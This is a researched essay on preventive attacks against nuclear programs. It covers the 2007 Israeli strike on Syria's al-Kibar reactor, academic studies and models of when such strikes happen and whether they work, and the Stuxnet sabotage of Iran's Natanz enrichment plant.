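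The design seems to have come from North Korea. Al-Bab (2026) notes that the building's shape and dimensions were very similar to those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Photographs taken inside the Syrian building showed further resemblances. According to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), Israeli agents also obtained letters between Syrian and North Korean officials, and a picture of Ibrahim Othman, who ran Syria's declared nuclear research, with a senior figure in the North Korean program.

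Nearly all of this evidence came from Israeli and American intelligence, and the Americans had been badly wrong about Iraq a few years earlier. Some Syrian testimony now supports it. In August 2026 a former director at the state's Scientific Studies and Research Centre told the broadcaster Al Sharq that North Korea had supplied the most important part of the expertise and design, while Syria provided the site, security and infrastructure. The IAEA has not investigated the North Korean link. Its director, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2026 that he had no mandate to do so (Newsbeast, *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ*, 2026). The United Nations no longer has a panel to pursue the question (Pescali, *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, 2026).

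Iran's part is much less certain. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman wrote that Iran paid for the reactor, but that Israeli and American intelligence disagreed about whether Iran knew what its money was buying. The American government named only North Korea when it made its case public.

### How late Israel found it

Syria began work at al-Kibar in the early 2000s, but Israel did not understand what it was building until March 2007. Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence at the time, said in 2026 that in 2006 his service knew "5 or 6 out of 100" of what there was to know. American officials had suspected nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea for years but could not say what the building was for.

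Syria had kept the reactor secret partly by avoiding the telephone. Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman, the Assad aide who reportedly ran the project, sent sensitive papers by motorcycle courier in envelopes sealed with wax. Staff who visited the site knew only their own tasks. Syria also seems to have left the building undefended. Assad later told the BBC that it had no air defence and offered this as proof of its innocence. Missile batteries in empty desert would have attracted attention, but their absence left the reactor exposed once Israel found it.

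Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, got its breakthrough in Vienna in early March 2007. While Othman attended an IAEA board meeting, its agents entered his lodgings and copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour. The files included photographs from inside the reactor building. Mossad's chief took them to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March.

Israeli military intelligence estimated that Israel had about two months before the reactor went into operation. The raid came six months after the break-in, so the analysts either made that estimate later in the year or were too pessimistic. But they were not far wrong, since Grossi said in 2026 that only loading the fuel remained. As at Osirak, Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started. If Mossad had copied the files a year later, Olmert might have faced a reactor that he could not destroy without contaminating the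 Euphrates, less than a kilometre away.

### Why Bush declined

Olmert asked President George W. Bush to destroy the reactor. American bombers could easily have done so, and Bush thought so too, but he refused because he doubted that he could justify the attack.

In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), President George W. Bush gives most weight to the judgement of his CIA director, Michael Hayden, in explaining why he did not order a strike. The agency had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. Bush told Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that he could not attack a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it was a weapons program. He also thought that bombing without warning or a public justification would cause a severe backlash. Vice President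 Dick Cheney favoured an American strike, but hardly any of Bush's other advisers agreed.

Bush proposed to expose the reactor, demand that Syria dismantle it under inspection, and keep force in reserve. Olmert thought this would give Assad time to start the reactor, after which force would be much harder to use. Both men accepted the photographs but disagreed about what the photographs proved and how long diplomacy could safely take. The invasion of Iraq had made American officials much more careful about what they concluded from such evidence. Israel was willing to act on less proof because failing to stop a real weapons program would have harmed it more than the United States.

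The evidence that Hayden lacked emerged 19 years later, when the IAEA linked one of the related Syrian sites to "planned reprocessing activities" in a September 2026 report, according to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The agency did not say that Syria had built a reprocessing plant or separated any plutonium, and Grossi cautioned that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged". Even so, a president who had known about that site in 2007 would have found a strike easier to defend.

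### The raid and the silence

Four F-15s and four F-16s took off from Israel shortly before midnight on 5 September, according to David Makovsky's 2012 account in *The New Yorker*. They flew up the Mediterranean coast, then east along the Syrian-Turkish border, while Israel jammed Syria's air defences. Shortly after midnight they dropped about 17 tons of explosives on the reactor building, and all eight returned. Israel had used about as many bombers against Osirak.

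Israeli leaders worried more about how Assad would respond than about whether they could destroy the building. He had missiles that could reach Israeli cities, chemical warheads for some of them, and an army on the Israeli border. Iraq had none of these while it was fighting Iran. According to Yadlin, his government had to settle three questions before attacking: whether the building was a military reactor, when it would start operating, and how Assad would probably react.

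Israel neither claimed the raid nor explained it, because its officials reasoned that Assad would feel less pressure to retaliate if nobody accused him of having lost a reactor. Bush suggested revealing the raid after a while to isolate Syria, but Olmert asked him not to. Several weeks after the attack, Assad used this silence to play it down, telling the BBC that Israel had hit an unfinished military building with nobody in it. By the following summer, Israel and Syria were holding indirect talks mediated by Turkey. Israel did not formally acknowledge the raid until March 2018.

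Because Israel and the United States kept quiet about the strike, Syria had time to remove the evidence. It demolished what was left of the reactor within weeks and put up a new building on the spot. By the time the United States published its photographs in April 2008, little was left above ground for inspectors to examine.

### What the inspectors could establish

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit al-Kibar once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the agency replied that their chemical composition did not fit that explanation. It asked to return, and to see three other places that it thought were connected with the reactor, but Syria refused. In May 2011 the agency reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month its board found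 Syria in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action.

The situation changed little for 13 years. The missing fuel worried people most, since a nearly finished reactor should have had some. During the civil war, some suspected it was at Marj as-Sultan, a site near Damascus, but the Carnegie Endowment (2013) cautioned that nobody was known to have seen uranium there.

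Assad allowed new sampling in 2024, a few months before rebels overthrew him, and samples from one of the three related sites contained particles of processed uranium. In a letter of 17 July 2026, his successors told the IAEA about a storage site that it had not known of, and Grossi visited it the next month. He said his inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach what was inside (Liechtenstein 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They counted about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in finished fuel rods. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so if al-Kibar was the same size, Syria had enough for a full first load. The agency also established that Syria had made the fuel itself. At al-Kibar, excavators uncovered cooling works that matched those of a reactor.

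On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board ended the finding of non-compliance without objection (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). The uranium is staying in Syria under IAEA supervision.

Israel in 2007 had therefore found the reactor but apparently not the fuel plant or the fuel. Yadlin said Israel had reckoned that any uranium would lose its value once the reactor was gone. That was correct for making bombs, but the leftover material still caused trouble. In the days after Assad fell, Israeli air strikes buried a store of nuclear material known as Site 99, according to Washington Examiner's *US negotiates deal for removal of nuclear material from covert Syrian site* (2026). Ynet's *IAEA to remove nuclear material from secret Syrian site after US-Israel deal* reported that Israel threatened to bomb the site again, and later feared that Syria was trying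 to get in, before Washington arranged for the IAEA to take charge. The IAEA has not said whether Site 99 is where it found the 73 tonnes.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

Inspectors have never confirmed that a second Syrian reactor or an enrichment plant existed. In January 2015 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported, from satellite images and intercepted conversations, that Syria might have one or the other underground near Qusayr, close to the Lebanese border. If that was right, Assad tried again. The IAEA has not established when Syria made the 55 tonnes of fuel rods. If Syria made some of them after the raid, part of the program continued for months or years without the reactor.

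The first reactor took about six years to build, so a replacement begun right after the 2007 strike would not have been ready before about 2013. Construction time therefore explains why Syria had no new reactor when the civil war began in 2011, but not why it apparently had not even started one.

Syria's fuel was useless without a reactor, and Syria had only one. Eight aircraft were therefore enough to stop the program, even though Israel had missed the fuel plant. Israel chose the right target, but the program depended on one building because Syria had bought a complete reactor of this kind. That dependence doesn't explain why Syria never restarted its program, since Iraq's Osirak reactor was also a chokepoint and Iraq turned to enrichment within months of losing it.

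Syria depended on North Korea to build its reactor and could not simply order another elsewhere. But North Korea does not seem to have stopped helping after the raid, as France did after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. American officials said in April 2008 that they had information that North Korean help had continued. Public exposure probably hindered the partnership more than the raid did, since any new North Korean shipment or building site would have drawn scrutiny. That exposure came mostly from the American government and the IAEA, and Olmert had argued against publicity.

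**Syria had little nuclear expertise at home.** Its declared program had a 30-kilowatt research reactor bought from China, which was useful for little beyond training. Syria turned out to have made its own fuel, so it had learned more than outsiders thought in 2008, but making fuel rods takes far less expertise than designing a reactor or a centrifuge. Israel made this weakness worse on 1 August 2008, when its commandos shot Suleiman dead at his summer house on the coast. Hardly anyone was allowed to see the whole project, so losing the man who did may have hurt it more than losing a scientist would have. Iraq in 1981 had several hundred nuclear scientists and Jafar to lead them, and Syria had no obvious equivalent.

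From 2011 Assad was fighting for survival in a civil war, short of money and losing territory. The war, which Israel did not cause, is enough to explain everything after that date, but it does not explain the three and a half years before.

Fear of another strike probably best explains why Assad did not try again in those years, though no published record shows what he thought. Within eleven months, Israel had bombed his reactor and killed the man in charge of it. Between those attacks, it had helped the CIA kill a senior commander of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied with Syria, in Damascus. He had to assume that Israel would find the next site too. Israel had shown that it had the margin to strike again, without having to do so. With a weak domestic program and an exposed supplier, Assad had a lot to lose by trying and little chance of success.

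### If the reactor had survived

If Israel had followed Bush's advice, diplomacy had failed, and the reactor had started at the end of 2007, the Americans estimated that the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for three to seven bombs by the spring of 2011. Syria would still have needed a plant to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, and there is no public evidence that it had worked on a bomb design. It could therefore have had a finished weapon before the civil war only if North Korea had supplied much more than a reactor.

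The war would then have reached the reactor. Rebels took the al-Kibar area early in 2013. The following year the jihadist group Islamic State took most of Deir ez-Zor province, which it held until 2017. Its fighters could not have run a reactor or separated plutonium from the spent fuel, but they could have spread contamination, by accident or on purpose. No one could have safely bombed the site or fought over it.

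This is the strongest argument for the raid, though Olmert could not have made it in 2007 because nobody expected the war. It should be discounted somewhat, because Assad would probably have defended a working reactor harder than an empty site, or moved the fuel west as the front approached. His government kept 73 tonnes of uranium walled up and out of rebel hands until it fell. Israel or the United States might also have struck later, at greater risk. But without the raid, a government that used nerve gas on its own towns during the war would have fought it with a stock of plutonium, and perhaps a bomb.

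## What studies of all the attacks from 1942 to 2007 found

Iraq and Syria each lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid. Iraq responded with a larger secret program, while Syria apparently gave up. To find a general pattern, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared all 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they concluded that strikes are more useful than sceptics say but less useful than advocates claim.

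### Sixteen attacks

They counted as an attack any use of force by a state against facilities linked to a nuclear weapons program, if it was meant to delay the bomb. They judged whether each attack had worked by estimating the delay it caused, using histories, reports in the nuclear trade press and an American government laboratory's survey of how states had acquired nuclear technology.

Peacetime strikes delayed programs, but the effect was "rather modest". Wartime attacks did worse. They often missed because the operation failed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were, as in Iraq in 1991.

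The difference probably comes more from the choice of targets than from peace. Israel's two surprise raids, the clearest peacetime cases, each hit a single reactor at a known location. A government already at war risks little by bombing a site it knows little about, so wartime attacks include more that were unlikely to succeed. The peacetime result also depends heavily on the Osirak raid in Iraq. A few months after the article came out, Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraqi sources found that the raid had set off a secret weapons program. If she is right, the evidence for a peacetime delay comes mainly from Syria.

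Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks which delayed a program came well before the threat was imminent, when international law supports them least and condemnation is most likely. Early programs are easier to wreck because they have fewer sites and less expertise to fall back on. But some would have stalled anyway, so if a country took a long time to get the bomb after an early strike, the strike may have caused little of the delay.

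Two of the wartime campaigns, against Norway's heavy-water plant and Iran's reactors at Bushehr, show how hard these judgements are.

### Norwegian heavy water, 1942–1944

German scientists chose heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, to slow the neutrons in their reactors. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in southern Norway, which Germany had occupied in 1940. British commandos tried to reach the plant in November 1942, but their gliders crashed and the Germans shot the survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain got into the plant at night and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water. The Germans repaired the plant within months. After the plant was bombed in November 1943, they decided to ship the remaining heavy water and equipment to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing Norwegian passengers.

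The Allies had help from people who knew the plant, and because they were already at war with Germany, they could strike four times in 15 months without provoking a war. Even so, each successful attack delayed the Germans by only months, until they gave up on the site.

Germany would almost certainly not have had a bomb before it surrendered in May 1945, even without the raids. The United States produced its first chain reaction in December 1942 and tested a plutonium bomb about 31 months later, after an enormous industrial effort. At that pace, Germany would have needed a working reactor by about September 1942, two months before the first raid, to have a plutonium bomb by the surrender. It never had one, and its last experiment, in early 1945, fell short of a chain reaction. The German army had given up control of the project in 1942 because it did not expect a weapon soon enough to affect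 the war.

The raids may well have denied Germany a working reactor, since its scientists were short of heavy water to the end, but they probably made no difference to whether Germany got the bomb. A researcher could reasonably record a delay if the question is about the reactor, or no effect if it is about the weapon. The Allies still had good reason to attack, because they did not learn until late 1944 how little progress the Germans had made.

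### Bushehr, 1984–1988

Iraq first bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Bushehr on 24 March 1984. West German engineers had begun building it before the 1979 revolution. Iraq bombed it several more times over the next four years, although Iran had backed an IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear installations. Raids in November 1987 killed a West German working on the project, and in 1991 the German government declined to help Iran restart it. Russia finished the plant, which began supplying electricity in 2011.

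Iraq therefore helped to delay a power station by many years, but it is much less clear that the raids delayed a bomb. A power reactor of this type is a poor source of weapons plutonium, and Fuhrmann describes the raids as part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy and industry, so they are doubtful cases under a definition that requires an intention to delay the bomb. In 1987, during the raids, Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts through Khan's network in Pakistan. Iraq never bombed the enrichment program that began with that purchase and later alarmed Israel and the United States.

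### Which programs governments attack

A year before the article on delay, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied what leads governments to attack. Their data covered 1941 to 2000 and included serious plans as well as attacks. A plan could count as serious if, for example, a leader or cabinet member privately argued for it. Besides the cases already described, Fuhrmann lists Egypt, which had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and Libya, which wanted to hit the same plant after the Osirak raid but could not interest Iraq or the Soviet Union in the idea.

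Fuhrmann and Kreps tested three signs that a government would feel threatened by another state's bomb: whether the two had fought before, whether the state building it was highly autocratic, and how far their foreign policies diverged. All three made an attack or a serious plan for one more likely. The estimated coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and a 2020 rerun with the original data and code produced the same result. In a logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, a coefficient of that size would multiply the odds of an attack or serious plan by about 17, with a 95% range from about 2.4 to about 120. Past fighting therefore clearly matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

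Algeria shows how the first factor works. It may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors. The evidence on autocracy is harder to interpret. Every state without the bomb that was attacked was undemocratic, while four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, considered or built nuclear weapons without being attacked. But Britain and France's alliance with the United States, the country best able to attack them, would probably have protected them under any form of government.

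In a later chapter, Fuhrmann argued that attackers also weigh their own military strength, the number of sites they would have to destroy and the likely costs, but he noted that many of these factors were insignificant in the statistical analysis. That result does not fit the view that superiority decides whether states attack, but part of the reason may be that the data include attacks that governments only considered. Libya, for example, could want to destroy Dimona without being able to. Strength may greatly affect whether a frightened government carries out a strike, even if it has little effect on whether the government considers one.

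### When preventive war pays

The statistics are more useful for identifying which programs are in danger than for predicting when an attack will come. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) addresses the timing with a mathematical model of two states bargaining over issues such as territory or influence. One state, here called the observer, already has nuclear weapons, and the other, the builder, can work on them in secret.

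In each period the observer either starts a war or offers the builder a share of what they dispute. A war settles the dispute for good. The observer's chance of winning is *p* before the builder has the bomb and a lower *pₙ* afterwards. War reduces the observer's payoff by *c* and the builder's by *k* in every later period, as fractions of the total at stake. The builder has to pass two technical stages, and in the second it has a chance λ of getting the bomb in each period. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, measures how much the states value the next period compared with this one.

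Without war, the bomb would improve the builder's bargaining position, and the observer would have to settle for *pₙ* + *k*. Fighting now is worth *p* − *c* per period. If the observer knows that the builder is in the second stage, it attacks when

δλ/(1 − δ) × (*p* − *pₙ* − *c* − *k*) > 1 − (*p* − *c*).

The bracket on the left is what the observer loses in each period after the bomb arrives, compared with having fought. The fraction in front of it grows when the bomb is likely to come sooner and when the observer cares more about the future. The right side is the most the observer could gain by waiting, which is the whole stake minus what war would have brought. War therefore happens only if taking everything in the meantime would not make up for what the observer would lose later.

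Suppose that the observer has a 90% chance of winning a war now and a 50% chance after the builder gets the bomb, that the builder's cost of war is 0.1, and that δ is 0.9 for a period of one year. If the observer's cost of war is 0.1, attacking is worthwhile once the builder has more than an 11% chance of getting the bomb each year. At a cost of 0.2, the threshold rises to 33%. At 0.3, the observer never attacks, however close the bomb is, because the two sides' combined cost of war equals the drop in the observer's chance of winning. The observer also never attacks at a cost of 0.1 if its chance of winning now is only 70%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a large military lead is not enough if the response would be costly, as American officials feared it would be in China in 1964.

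In the first stage the observer can usually wait, because the builder is unlikely to get the bomb in the next period. Bas and Coe show that the builder always invests unless an agreement restrains it, since starting brings no punishment.

The model leaves out limited strikes, which is a serious omission for this history. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq, for example, did not win a final settlement. A raid that only delays a program needs a different test. Let *q* be the chance that the program is real, *L* the harm per year from living with the rival's bomb, and *T* the delay in years. Ignoring discounting, the raid is worthwhile if *q* × *L* × *T* is greater than the attacker's losses from carrying it out. If the target works harder in response, *T* can be zero or negative, and the raid is then not worthwhile however small those losses are.

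### What secrecy does to the calculation

The observer rarely knows which stage the builder has reached. In the model, it sometimes gets a reliable report and sometimes gets nothing, and when it gets nothing it has to infer the builder's progress from the lack of a report. Bas and Coe derive the probability that the builder has reached the second stage after a given number of periods without a report. The table applies their formula to a builder with a 20% chance of completing the first stage each year.

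| Years without news | Second stage is slow (10% chance of finishing each year) | Second stage is quick (50% chance of finishing each year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 11% |
| 4 | 52% | 22% |
| 12 | 85% | 25% |

Suspicion keeps growing if the last stage is slow, until the observer may attack without any new evidence. If the last stage is quick, suspicion levels off at 25%, because a builder that had reached the second stage would probably have tested a bomb by now. This leveling off depends on the model's assumption that everyone learns of a finished bomb at once, but South Africa announced its bombs only after it had dismantled them.

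An observer acting on suspicion can be wrong, so the model allows for "mistaken" preventive wars against a program much less advanced than the observer feared. Much depends on chance, because neither side controls when the program makes progress or when the observer learns of it.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) reached a related conclusion by treating a nuclear program as a choice, unlike economic growth, which can shift the balance of power whether or not anyone wants it to. If a rival could see that choice perfectly, the threat of attack would deter it, so nobody would start a program and nobody would have to fight. If the choice is hidden, a state may hope to finish its bomb before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. A state with no program then has to prove that it has none, which Iraq failed to do in 2003.

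Bas and Coe doubt that better intelligence always prevents proliferation, as Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains. Good monitoring makes the observer more likely to catch an advanced program, but it also reassures the observer when a program is at an early stage. The observer then holds off, and the builder may finish before the next reliable report. Measures meant to slow a program can backfire in a similar way if they make the observer think it has time.

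Bas and Coe also compared the model with 219 peacetime cases. An attack was about 6% likely when estimates put the bomb less than four years away, and 1.9% likely when they put it further off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely in the nearer group. These rates imply between 4 and 13 attacks in total, so coding one or two cases differently would noticeably change the comparison.

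The model suggests that governments wait until the bomb seems close, while Kreps and Fuhrmann found that strikes worked when it was still far off. Both can be true if attackers overestimate how close the bomb is. Begin believed Iraq was close to a bomb when he struck in 1981, but historians later learned that it was still far from one.

An agreement can also remove the need to attack. In a separate article, Bas and Coe argued that two sides can make a deal only if costly conflict would otherwise follow. Deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, but a late one has to be more generous and backed by the threat of immediate conflict. A government that expects the generous late offer will refuse the early one and keep building. North Korea's 1994 agreement looks like a late deal, since Washington made generous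 promises while it was prepared to risk war.

### Programs that an ally stopped

South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear attempts without being attacked. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) describes how the United States used its security leverage in the 1970s to make South Korea drop the purchase of a French reprocessing plant, and to press Taiwan over a heavy-water reactor. Canada had supplied Taiwan's reactor, which was of the same general type as the one India used for its 1974 test.

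South Korea relied on American protection against North Korea, and Taiwan relied on it against China. If South Korea had built a bomb and lost the alliance as a result, it might have been less safe than before. The United States could threaten to withdraw protection that both governments needed every day, so it did not have to find every laboratory or destroy anything. It also had unusually good access, because American officials and engineers worked in both countries and Taiwan depended on American nuclear fuel.

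American pressure did not stop Taiwan's program at once. Secret work continued into the 1980s, and the reactor closed for good only in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. Washington could apply the same pressure again with little risk, while an attacker that discovers a rebuilt program has to risk another war. Neither South Korea nor Taiwan has built a bomb in the decades since, a longer delay than even the most optimistic defenders of the Osirak raid claim.

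Pressure on a dependent ally does not always work. Israel also relied on American goodwill, but it built the bomb in the 1960s despite American pressure for inspections at Dimona. Pakistan got its bomb while receiving American aid, partly because Washington needed its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. A protector has to be willing to use its leverage. The method also can't be used against an enemy, which already expects hostility and has no protection to lose. Attacks tend to happen where this kind of pressure is missing, so a direct comparison of the two methods is biased against force.

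### The missing control group

In a simple comparison, attacks seem to work extremely well. Fuhrmann's list of targets includes four states without the bomb whose programs were attacked: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. None of the four had a bomb when the study of delay appeared in 2011. Governments seriously considered attacking five others but left them alone while they were still building: Israel, China, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. All five got the bomb. If attacks made no difference, the chance of a split this clean would be 1 in 126.

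But states did not choose their targets at random. Germany lost a world war, inspectors dismantled Iraq's program after another war, Syria collapsed into civil war, and Iran was still enriching uranium in 2011. Several of the five states that escaped attack could hit back hard or had powerful allies, which also made it easier for them to finish. The comparison also omits programs that nobody seriously planned to attack. Sweden, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan all explored or pursued the means to make a bomb and stopped, so an attacked program that ended might have ended without the attack.

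The sixteen attacks also provide fewer than sixteen independent pieces of evidence, because several hit the same program in the same war. If researchers count the Norwegian raids separately, their view of the German program affects several entries.

Expert judgements about whether an attack worked can also be wrong. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, an Iraqi site connected with electromagnetic enrichment. Fuhrmann writes that the strike significantly curtailed Iraq's work with that method. But if Saddam had already ended the program in 1991, as the Iraq Survey Group concluded, there was little left to curtail. Before the group's report, a careful scholar might reasonably have recorded the strike as a success, and scholars could make the same mistake about any recent attack whose target has not opened its archives.

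Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, report that Kreps and Fuhrmann wanted past strikes examined more closely and would neither rule out force nor rely on it. The conditions that had helped in Iraq and Syria were mostly absent in Iran, which could also threaten shipping in the Gulf.

Measuring how long an attack delayed its target also leaves out the effect on other governments. RAND describes the argument that strikes deter them by making them expect to lose more if they pursue a bomb. If so, a raid that failed to stop its target could still prevent a program elsewhere. Other governments might instead learn to hide their plants, or decide that they need a bomb to avoid being attacked. Testing these claims would require knowing which programs governments never started and why, and such decisions seldom leave a public record.

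## Stuxnet and other sabotage of Iran's enrichment program, 2007–2024

The studies of attacks on nuclear facilities stop in 2007. That autumn, an agent installed malicious software, later named Stuxnet, on computers in Iran, and it went on to break centrifuges at Natanz, the country's main enrichment plant. Over the next 14 years, attackers also killed at least five Iranian scientists and set off two explosions at the plant. Iran was enriching uranium to under 5% when this campaign began and to 60% when Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025. The program shrank only once in that time, under a 2015 agreement with six powers.

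### What Stuxnet did

Most of the centrifuges at Natanz were IR-1s, which Iran built from a design that Khan had stolen in Europe. Up to a tenth of them failed in an ordinary year, according to officials close to the IAEA cited in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner (2013) explained that Iran could tolerate these failures because it could make centrifuges faster than they broke, and because a protection system cut off each failing machine so that the rest could keep running.

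Stuxnet infected the controllers, the small industrial computers that operate a plant's valves and motors. An early version, active by late 2007, let the gas pressure in some centrifuges rise too high. A later version, from about 2009, made them spin at the wrong speeds. Both versions wore out or broke the fragile rotors while the operators saw normal readings.

The early version of Stuxnet interfered with only six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of 164 centrifuges, in a module at Natanz. Analysts do not know why the attackers chose a third of the cascades, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggested that this could let many machines fail without making the operators suspicious.

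The attackers lost control of the later version. It reached roughly 100,000 computers around the world, probably on the laptops of contractors who worked at Natanz and for other clients, and security researchers identified it in 2010. Langner noted that the attackers had no technical means of switching it off in an infected controller, so only Iran could have ended the attack.

### What the attack required

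Stuxnet, which some people now treat as a model for quietly disabling a rival's AI project, depended on help that few governments could have assembled. The attackers needed to know what equipment Natanz used, down to the type of controller and the electrical drives connected to it. IAEA inspectors visited the plant regularly, but Iran had never let them see that equipment in enough detail to identify it. If Natanz was the target, as almost everyone now believes, the attackers knew more about its equipment than the inspectors did.

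In early 2006 the developers tested a version of the software in the United States and showed the results to President Bush, who then approved the operation, according to Kim Zetter's 2026 Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The journalist David Sanger reported that the testers used centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003. These came from the same stolen design as Iran's, so the United States in effect had a small copy of the plant it wanted to damage.

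The control network at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the attackers needed another way to get the software in. A Dutch agent got it into the plant in 2007. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment* reported that a Dutch newspaper had identified him in 2024 as an engineer. After the attackers lost that kind of direct access, they seem to have relied on removable drives and contractors' computers, which is why the later version spread so widely.

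The operation took years, even for two governments with some of the best intelligence services in the world. The attackers registered the internet addresses for controlling Stuxnet in November 2005, installed it about two years later, and probably caused their most visible damage about two years after that. No government had openly claimed the operation by July 2026, according to WTOP News' *America 250* (2026).

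### Counting the damage

The IAEA recorded how many centrifuges were installed at Natanz and how many were enriching uranium. The figures in the table below come from Albright's institute, which tabulated the IAEA's counts. Module A26, the second of three, was the worst affected. The third, A28, had not started enriching.

| Date of IAEA count | Cascades enriching, whole plant | Centrifuges enriching | Cascades disconnected in A26 (of 18) |
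|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 28 | 4,592 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 24 | 3,936 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 24 | 3,936 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 6 |

Iran disconnected 11 cascades in module A26, containing 1,804 centrifuges, in the three months to the end of January 2010. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009. Poor construction, which they also considered, would not explain why A26 took so long to fail, and would be odd because the older module ran fairly well. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Langner cautioned that the breakdowns visible in IAEA reports could in theory have had another cause.

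Fewer centrifuges were enriching uranium, but output rose by over a third. The plant made roughly 85 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month in the autumn of 2009 and between 115 and 120 in the first half of 2010, by the IAEA's figures, which count the weight of uranium hexafluoride. Iran had evidently got better at running the machines that still worked, although Albright and colleagues thought those machines should have produced far more.

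The damage may still have slowed Iran's enrichment. In January 2010, 23 cascades made close to 120 kilograms of low-enriched material a month, or about 5 kilograms each. Another 12 cascades, in A26, were not enriching. At the same rate, they would have added about 60 kilograms a month, or some 700 a year. Analysts at the time usually estimated that a first bomb would require a tonne or somewhat more of this material, so the idle cascades may have reduced Iran's output by more than half a bomb's worth a year. But Stuxnet was probably not the only reason they were idle, and Iran had already made about two tonnes.

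In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped all enrichment at Natanz. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was the reason. Iran gave no explanation, and it may have stopped the plant to clean its computers. By autumn 2011 the plant was getting about as much enriched uranium from each kilogram of feed as in the summer of 2009, just before the infection, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011).

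### The argument about whether it worked

David Albright and his colleagues at that institute considered Stuxnet a temporary setback. According to Iran Times, they wrote in February 2011 that it had delayed the centrifuge program during 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. They called the effect "significant" and said it had "rattled" the Iranians (Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011)).

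The institute argued in part that Iran could not replace its losses indefinitely. It thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. Iran had deployed about 9,000 and lost perhaps another 1,000 to ordinary breakage, which would have left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Losing 1,000 to Stuxnet would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve. The argument was reasonable in 2011 but turned out to be wrong. By 2015 Iran had installed about 18,000 IR-1s at its two enrichment plants, so it must have found more material than the institute expected.

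Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, thought Stuxnet had barely set the program back. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she argued that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. She saw no setback in the data but accepted that the program might have grown faster without the attack, which would mean that Stuxnet delayed it even though it kept growing.

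Her boldest claim was that Stuxnet had been "of net benefit to Iran" if Iran wanted a bomb or the ability to build one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she argued that the attack made Iran guard its plants more carefully, which would make another attack harder. She also argued that Iran could progress quietly because other governments believed its program had suffered a major setback.

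Later events don't support either reason very well. Saboteurs damaged Natanz badly in 2020 and 2021, so any precautions Iran took after Stuxnet were not enough. Foreign governments did not relax either. The Security Council tightened sanctions on Iran in June 2010, and the European Union stopped buying its oil in 2012.

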